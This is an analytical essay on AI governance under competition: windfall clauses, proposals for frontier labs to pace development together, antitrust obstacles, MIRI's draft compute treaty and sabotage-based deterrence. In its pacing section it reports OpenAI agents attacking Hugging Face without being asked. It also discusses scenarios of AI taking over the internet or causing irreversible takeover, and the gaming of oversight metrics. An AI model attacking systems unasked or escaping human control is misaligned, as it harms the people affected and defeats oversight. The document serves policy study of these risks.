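*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two rivals and finds that splitting the prize equally between them removes the incentive to deploy AI early for fear of losing. A windfall clause instead gives the money to the public, which reassures the losing developer only if that developer cares about the people who benefit.

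### Objections and replies

One objection is that the clause starts too late. *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by the research group Collective Intelligence Project, points out that a firm owes large sums only once it has enormous power, which it could use to evade the contract. Governments would probably step in before then. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world product at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. Breaking a firm that earned 10% of world product into ten equal parts would cut the payment owed under the clause by 95%, even if total profit stayed the same.

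CIP would rather spread the benefits earlier, for example by sharing computing resources between countries or helping more people own shares in AI companies. But it understates how much money the clause would raise. It says a firm with profits equal to 10% of world product would donate 1.81% of those profits. The 1.81% is a share of world product, which is ten times as much money.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of the criticism about power. They suggest giving recipients shares in the company and access to AI that could help them in court, but concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. They also see the clause as one of several measures, and CIP agrees that redistribution may still be necessary.

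Another objection is that the clause could make races worse by giving chief executives more power. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post, gives the example of an executive who owns 10% of a firm. Without the clause, the executive receives 10% of the profits. If the firm donates half its profits and the executive chooses where that half goes, the executive receives 5% of the profits and directs another 50%. Many technology executives have strong political views and might race harder to stop a rival from controlling that much money.

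A commenter replied that the original proposal would pay the money to a trust outside the company's control. The post's author answered that they knew of no firm that had set up such a trust, and that management would have a lot of influence over its design. If all the firms named the same beneficiaries in advance, as the post suggests, there would be much less to dispute.

Firms that don't sign could also have an advantage, because investors may prefer a company that can keep all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause takes large sums only from firms that are already extremely successful. They also suggest letting signatories issue new shares with a prior claim on the windfall, so that new investors would lose nothing, though this would leave less for the public. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives. Having more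 competitors makes the signatories' disadvantage worse, since any competitor might refuse to sign.

### Designs that depend less on concentration

The clause could handle many firms better if it applied its brackets to the signatories' combined profits and divided the total donation among them in proportion to profit. Combined profits of 10% of world product would then yield donations of 1.8% of world product, whether one firm earned the profits or a hundred did. But a fairly small firm would have to donate 18% of its profit because its rivals were doing well, which would give it a strong reason not to sign.

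Taxes avoid that problem because firms can't refuse to join. If profits were 10% of world product, a flat 20% tax would collect 2% of world product, however many firms shared the profits. If competition reduced profits to 2%, the tax would still collect 0.4%, while the clause would collect 0.015% from five equal firms. Nayebi estimates that if the government collected 14.5% of the income from AI, which is close to the current effective corporate tax rate, it could pay every American adult $12,000 a year once AI was 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on the tasks it can do. If the government collected a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

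The clause's main advantage over taxes is that it could share money worldwide. A national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, and companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. O'Keefe and colleagues also thought in 2020 that persuading a few firms would be easier than passing a large tax.

Governments could also own shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill Senator Bernie Sanders filed in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would take half the shares of every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue. It covers chip, data centre and robotics companies as well as developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It could cover a hundred large developers as easily as one, and the public would still benefit if profits moved from developers to chip makers. If the gains went to buyers instead, the public would benefit only as buyers.

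Nayebi mentions royalties on scarce computing power as one way to finance a public fund. Such a levy would raise money even if competition left developers with no profit, though they would pass some of the cost on to customers. It would also make safety tests more expensive, and it would raise less if better algorithms reduced compute use.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI used to have something similar to a windfall clause, a cap that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. The cap had the same weakness as a windfall clause, since it did nothing unless returns were extreme. The company now has a charitable foundation that may receive part of its profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*. The foundation has committed $25 billion, starting with health, disease research and protection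 against AI risks, and this commitment does not depend on extreme profits.

OpenAI has also discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Sam Altman was suggesting that all leading AI companies give 5%. Tom's Hardware notes that this is far less than the 50% in Sanders's bill. Sanders's office said the bill would create a $7 trillion fund and pay every American $1,000 a year. A 5% stake in the same companies would pay each American about $100 a year.

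Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei wrote in June that the main challenge could be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" (Fortune, 2026), and Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. But Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan for companies to donate shares.

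None of these is a binding promise to share extreme profits, and the share donations were still only proposals in October, when Cameron (2026) criticised them in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned 5% of each leading company would lose money if new competitors drove down profits, so it might become less willing to let them in.

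## Can the leading companies slow down together while others keep going?

Pacing would change how soon powerful AI arrives, whereas profit-sharing promises take effect only after AI has made a company very rich. Unlike a company that pauses alone, leading companies that all slowed down by the same amount would lose ground only to developers outside the agreement.

### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

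In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on technologies that could threaten human survival, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) objects that the labs would have had little use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control models that can.

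Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed making pauses depend on test results. Felstead calls theirs the most developed pause proposal, and describes it roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and stop developing similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
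5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

More members would mean more pauses, because one developer's failure can stop all of them. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of failing a test in a given quarter, at least one would fail in 27% of quarters with three developers, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. Real failures would overlap more, since developers at the same level tend to reach a dangerous capability at about the same time. Still, a careful developer in a large group could spend much of its time paused because of other companies' models, which would give it a reason to leave.

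In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a number that later rose to 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though it does not call for one. Its reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

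### Amodei's plans

By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. An extra year or two for alignment research could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which bind different parties:

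- Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their commitments. Anthropic has bound itself to this step and wants governments to require it of other frontier companies.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
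- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Only the third step would apply to Chinese developers. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but the third is probably the hardest, so there could be a long period when American companies had slowed down and Moonshot and DeepSeek had not.

In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limits, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A law could bind companies that don't want to slow down. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build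 powerful AI first.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has the largest effect if AI is speeding up research a lot, so people who doubt that it is would give up little by accepting it. Companies could still sell their newest models, so the public would see new capabilities before the companies used them internally.

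The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule depends on the number of developers. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. In its example, the project assumes three frontier companies and accepts a total risk of around 40%, down from 75% at full speed, with each company averaging about 1% a month. Three companies at 1% a month would reach 40% in about 17 months. For the same total over the same period, ten companies would each be limited to 0.3% a month, and fifty companies to 0.06%.

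### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit in November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Both are lower for better models. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

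Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but described three drawbacks.

The first problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,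 released almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, though they might miss subtler ones.

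Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this also applies to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

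Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the limit as one part of a larger plan, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki didn't say who would judge it. The three worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use. If those algorithms leaked, developers outside the agreement could use them immediately.

A fixed limit can also increase the number of developers at the frontier. Followers can keep improving until they reach the limit, so if it stays in place for longer than their lag, they catch up with the leaders, and two developers at the frontier could become seven. In most versions of the 2013 race model, a larger number of equal competitors makes a race more dangerous, so the race could be more dangerous after the limit is lifted than it was before.

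### Larsen and Dean's limit on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how long it took, and sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count towards the limit. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

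In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% in serving customers. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

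The cap would cut the example company's research compute by a factor of about 4.3. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments don't all run well in parallel. If the same relationship holds here, the cap would slow research to about half its previous speed.

In the full version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says don't improve capabilities. With extra auditing, they think the error could stay at around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%.

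Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing plan short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Without them, for instance, a company that promised not to use its newest model for research could break the promise on chips that nobody was monitoring.

Dean and Larsen also include an appendix on limiting the scheme to frontier companies. Comparing developers' research compute is one way to see what such a limit requires. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 15% cap would leave it about 255,000 for capabilities research. A developer with fewer than that in total could use them all for capabilities research and still have less compute for it than OpenAI.

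By this test, most small developers could safely be exempt, but the largest Chinese ones might not be. Parrack's figure of 3.5 compares a leading American company with a Chinese one. If the Chinese company spent 64% of its compute on capabilities research, that research would use compute equal to 18% of the American company's total, slightly more than the cap allows. Exempting many small developers could also be a problem. Five developers, each with a tenth as much compute as the leader, would together have more than three times the leader's capped amount. They would duplicate some of each other's experiments, but if they published their models and methods, each could build on what the others learned.

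### How soon would the followers catch up?

If the leaders slow to half speed while the followers continue at full speed, the followers catch up by half a month of progress every month, so a seven-month lag closes in 14 months. If the leaders stop completely, it closes in seven.

This calculation ignores how much the followers copy from the leaders' models and papers. Let *L* be the lag in months, *s* the leaders' speed as a fraction of their normal speed, and *a* the share of the followers' progress that comes from their own resources. If the rest of their progress slows in step with the leaders, the followers' speed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. They gain *a*(1 − *s*) months of progress each month and catch up after

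*L*/(*a*(1 − *s*)) months.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China in capability. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China distils American models and uses American algorithms. If the lag is seven months, *a* is 7/12, or about 58%.

| Share of followers' progress that is their own | Catch-up if leaders stop | Catch-up at half speed | Catch-up at three-quarters speed | Delay the leaders gain |
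|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 19 months | 37 months | 9 months |
| 58% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 56 months | 112 months | 28 months |

The last column shows how long the slowdown has delayed the leaders, compared with going at full speed, by the time the others catch up. The delay is *L*/*a*, so it doesn't depend on how much the leaders slow down. A slight slowdown spreads over several years the same delay that a full stop uses up at once. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's conclusion that pacing within the United States can gain at most a year or so. Larsen and Dean's plan would therefore use up about the whole lead.

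Since the time is limited, the leaders have to choose when to use it. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of it for late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI can do more of the safety research. But if the leaders wait, governments may change their minds or recognise the critical moment only after it has passed.

The value of *a* is uncertain. *America First* says that Kimi K3 definitely borrows from American models, and that pacing in the United States would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. It adds that American companies have adopted several important techniques from Chinese ones, so some of the leaders' progress depends on the followers. The sum also depends on followers having less to copy as soon as the leaders slow down. In practice, followers could spend some months catching up on what the leaders had already done, which would close the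 gap sooner.

Theft could end the delay much more abruptly. Parrack says the United States effectively has no lead if China can steal model weights or copy secret algorithms. Leading companies are not on track to keep out a state's spies. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States might even have a larger lead over China in superhuman AI if it slowed down and secured its models first.

Parrack also believes that the United States could recover if it lost its lead in capability, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Slowing down may also be less of a disadvantage than the table suggests, since careless development causes setbacks too. In 2026, for example, safety failures led OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

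### Competition law

American companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements without considering the reasons for them, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a court could see a joint pause as such a deal.

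The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that decides on its own to stop has made no agreement, so a court has little to object to. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can tell it to stop, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits what another can sell. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk. The commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also evidence of an agreement.

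A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could reply that their case involves catastrophic risks to people who never bought their products, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that. But they could spend years in court before finding out, and might have to pay three times the damages if they lost.

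Four consumers filed the first lawsuit within days of Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

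Government backing could remove much of this risk. The simplest solution would be a law requiring frontier developers to stop when their models reached certain capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

Smaller changes would help less. An earlier article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Alternatively, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidance saying they would judge such cooperation under the rule of reason. Companies can already ask these agencies about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security, another legal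 publication. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill, introduced in July, that covers sharing information about frontier models' risks, which is far less than agreeing to stop work.

Some lawyers, including Miller in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argue that existing antitrust law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. This is more reassuring for companies that want to test models together than for those that want to delay them.

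### Would a slowdown protect the companies that are already ahead?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics suspect that the leading companies would agree to stop competing while they were still ahead, so that they could spend less on research and keep selling the models they had. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC chair also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

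Earlier in the year, a White House economic adviser had praised competition between developers, saying the country is blessed to have at least five frontier labs, which keep overtaking each other (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Pacing would deliberately reduce that rivalry.

Thompson (2026) points out in *Frontier Overhangs* that the companies may be sincere and still benefit. Asking who gains from a particular design is therefore more useful than guessing at motives. A slowdown that binds only the leaders is a poor way to protect them, since their lead would disappear in a year or two. In Larsen and Dean's plan, the leaders would also sell more of what they already have, whereas a cartel normally sells less to raise prices. In one version of the plan's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, which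 could make existing models cheaper, although customers would have to wait longer for better ones.

The charge is stronger against a slowdown that binds everyone. A newcomer with 1% of the leader's chips would have little hope of catching up if it could use only 15% of its own chips for capabilities research. But exempting newcomers also lets followers close the gap. A slowdown therefore can't fully protect both safety and competition. The more followers it covers, the more it favours the companies already at the top.

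One partial answer is to let someone other than the leading companies decide. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one company. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and wants a narrow one with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. A regulator could, for example, require companies to keep prices and sales plans out of their safety talks, and end the slowdown on a fixed date unless the evidence of danger still justified it.

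### When is a voluntary slowdown not enough?

A voluntary slowdown needs every frontier developer to take part. If one equally capable company stays out, the lag in the catch-up calculation is zero and the others gain no delay. Leicht and Singer (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Leicht says that one major developer's refusal would leave almost as much risk as before, and wants the government to turn any industry consensus into law. Even a handful of companies may find it hard to agree. According to *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* in The Information, Altman described to OpenAI's staff in October three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information predicted that OpenAI would discover how difficult a joint slowdown would be.

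The leaders can gain some time by slowing down even if followers many months behind don't join them. But any follower might catch up unusually fast, perhaps by finding a better method or stealing a leader's weights. Suppose each follower independently has a 10% chance of doing this before the leaders finish the safety work they slowed down for. The chance that at least one does is 41% with five followers and more than half with seven. If each follower's chance is only 5%, it takes 14 followers for the combined chance to exceed half. These probabilities are guesses, but they suggest that leaders can rely on voluntary restraint if there are only a few distant followers, and that with around ten they would need a way to compel the others to slow down.

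An American law could compel American followers to slow down, but it could slow foreign ones only indirectly, for instance by requiring better protection against distillation and theft. To gain much more than a year, the United States would need China's cooperation. The Chinese government has pushed back against a slowdown, but *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy experts are sceptical of the idea rather than opposed to it.

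## Can governments hold each other back when many countries could build advanced AI?

A treaty can reduce the number of parties that have to comply, because each government answers for all the developers on its territory. By June 2026, seven developers in two countries had matched GPT-5. If each party has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them comply is 70% when the parties are the seven developers and 90% when they are the two governments.

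This only helps if governments are willing and able to police their developers. If a government has a 99% chance of keeping each domestic developer within the rules for a year, the chance that all of them comply is about 95% with five developers and 60% with fifty. The number of companies still matters, but as a problem for each government's police and regulators rather than for diplomats.

A government might also run a secret project because it wants the forbidden technology for itself. Or the work might cross borders, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The treaty then has to make each of the three governments responsible for its part of the work.

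### MIRI's draft agreement

Few people had drafted a treaty of this kind when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's 2025 draft is a more recent attempt. It aims to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades, and works roughly as follows:

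1. **Training.** Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
2. **Existing chips.** Within 120 days, members move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The owners can keep using their chips remotely.
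3. **New chips.** Members follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and stop production wherever they can't do this.
4. **Use.** Inspectors check what the chips are doing, with help from cameras and measurements of power use. Slow connections between chips could let people run finished models while making it hard to train new ones. If nobody can verify what a chip is doing, it stays off.
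5. **Research.** Members restrict work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model across scattered sites. They interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.
6. **Outsiders.** Members don't sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. If a country still works towards superintelligence, they can impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

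The limits on chips and training complement each other. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The research limits keep this protection from weakening. MIRI assumes that without them, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years, 16 H100s could do in under three months what now takes them two years. At the sixfold annual rate in the more recent estimate, the same work would take 20 days.

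Delay has already made the draft harder to apply. MIRI thought in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. After a year of sixfold progress in training efficiency, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²³ to hold models to the same capability. MIRI also assumed that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on preventing new training. METR's finding that Anthropic's models may have passed its threshold for automated research by July 2026 makes that assumption doubtful. Inspectors might now also have to check what existing models are being used for, which MIRI expects to be much harder.

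### Which provisions assume few chip-holding states?

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could add members, but all its proactive decisions would need consensus. MIRI says the agreement can respond faster if few parties have to approve changes. If each member independently has a 90% chance of approving a necessary change, a council of two would approve it 81% of the time and a council of ten 35% of the time.

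The agreement's treatment of outsiders depends on members controlling the supply of chips. Countries that join can make and use AI chips under supervision, while countries that stay out can't buy them. This resembles the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol, and it should work while TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. It would work much less well if a country outside the agreement could make good chips and sell them to others, so the number of countries that can make chips matters more here than the number of developers.

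The draft also lets members keep their chips, so a member could withdraw and quickly start a dangerous training run. If each chip-holding state had a 1% chance of doing this each year, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be 18% with two states and 87% with twenty. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give everyone else a decade or more to respond. MIRI decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, but the council could cap chip production to make a sudden withdrawal less dangerous.

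Other provisions depend on how many sites and people must be watched. Data centres with 100,000 AI chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. MIRI is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and if many of them could do the critical work, the research limits would be much harder to enforce.

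MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the two governments would have to bring in or restrain everyone else during that time. MIRI expects nearly all countries to follow if both superpowers are convinced of the danger, but it concedes that the political will doesn't exist yet.

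Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a long slowdown instead of a halt. In its scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal among all major world powers, with several companies in several countries slowly developing more capable AI. The companies would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as human geniuses, and concentrate on alignment research, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan. MIRI would stop well before that point, because it doesn't trust anyone to train such systems safely.

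Plan A would deliberately increase the number of developers at the frontier. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau explains that the plan makes AI research transparent and lets many companies and countries catch up, so that no small group has a monopoly on superintelligence. It can allow this because it controls computing power rather than relying on a few developers to restrain themselves. But it still depends on dangerous progress requiring large data centres and scarce chips. According to the summary, governments would track 98.5% of chips and are expected to have about ten years before people can build up computing power that nobody can track.

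Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If 98.5% of them were tracked, the other 300,000 would be enough for a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If ten states each hid a tenth of those 300,000, each would still have enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Whether it is acceptable to leave 1.5% of chips untracked depends on whether the open projects pause. A secret project using those chips would struggle to overtake open projects that keep advancing with the other 98.5%, but it could catch up and pass them during a pause. MIRI argues that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, not their share of the total, and this seems right for any plan that includes a long pause.

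### Did it work for nuclear weapons?

Governments have already tried to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there could be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It probably isn't the only reason the number stayed low, since some countries never wanted the weapons and others relied on a nuclear-armed ally.

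A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial plants that inspectors can watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and MIRI quotes its figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI chips also come from a few specialised factories, so the agency's methods are a reasonable model for tracking them.

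The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak partly because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't. Thieves who copy a model's weights can also run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas stealing a bomb gives them only one. Businesses also use AI chips for ordinary work, so a treaty can't treat every large collection of them as suspicious.

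A superintelligence treaty would also need a better record than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway, while North Korea joined and later left. Four exceptions among almost 200 countries are tolerable if nobody uses the weapons. But MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could destroy humanity, so its agreement would have to prevent every exception. The NPT also let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. MIRI's draft would stop the leading AI countries too, which is fairer to other countries but requires more of the two governments that have to start it.

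Arms control has often covered only what governments could verify. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty that did the same might ban large training runs but allow small ones, which would be safe only while small runs can't produce anything catastrophic.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that doesn't expect a treaty to hold could threaten to disable a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states will do this anyway. A rival that builds superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else, so other states would rather disable the project than wait to see which happens. If every state expects this, none can gain by rushing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction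 (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

For the threat to work, a state must notice a dangerous project, know whom to threaten and be able to stop it. This is easiest with two superpowers and a few enormous data centres. As more states start projects, each state has more projects to watch and more chances to make a mistake. The table assumes that every state has one large project, watches all the others, and has a 2% chance each year of mistaking any given harmless project for a dangerous one.

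| States with large projects | Projects to watch, added up over all states | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 90 | 84% |

Attribution also gets harder when many countries could build advanced AI. If someone sabotages an American data centre and only China has a motive, the United States knows whom to blame. With ten suspects, it might retaliate against the wrong one or not retaliate at all. And if a developer trains its model on rented chips in several countries, it isn't clear which government to threaten.

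More states could strengthen deterrence in one way, because only one of them needs to act to disable a project. But each might leave that to another state to avoid the risk of retaliation. They would also have to stop every dangerous project, including any too small to detect.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race because it slows both sides down, but argues that it probably can't halt AI progress permanently and could lead to war. The paper adds that if developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

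Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly answer the worry about war. They think an all-out American project to build superintelligence would typically cause extreme escalation by itself, so a state can't avoid the danger by racing. This is a good reason to prefer deterrence to a race between two superpowers, but it doesn't help much if the projects are too well protected to sabotage or too numerous to watch.

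Deterrence and treaties can also support each other. MIRI's draft keeps the threat of disruption as a last resort, and gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable if a member broke the agreement.

### Where the United States and China stand

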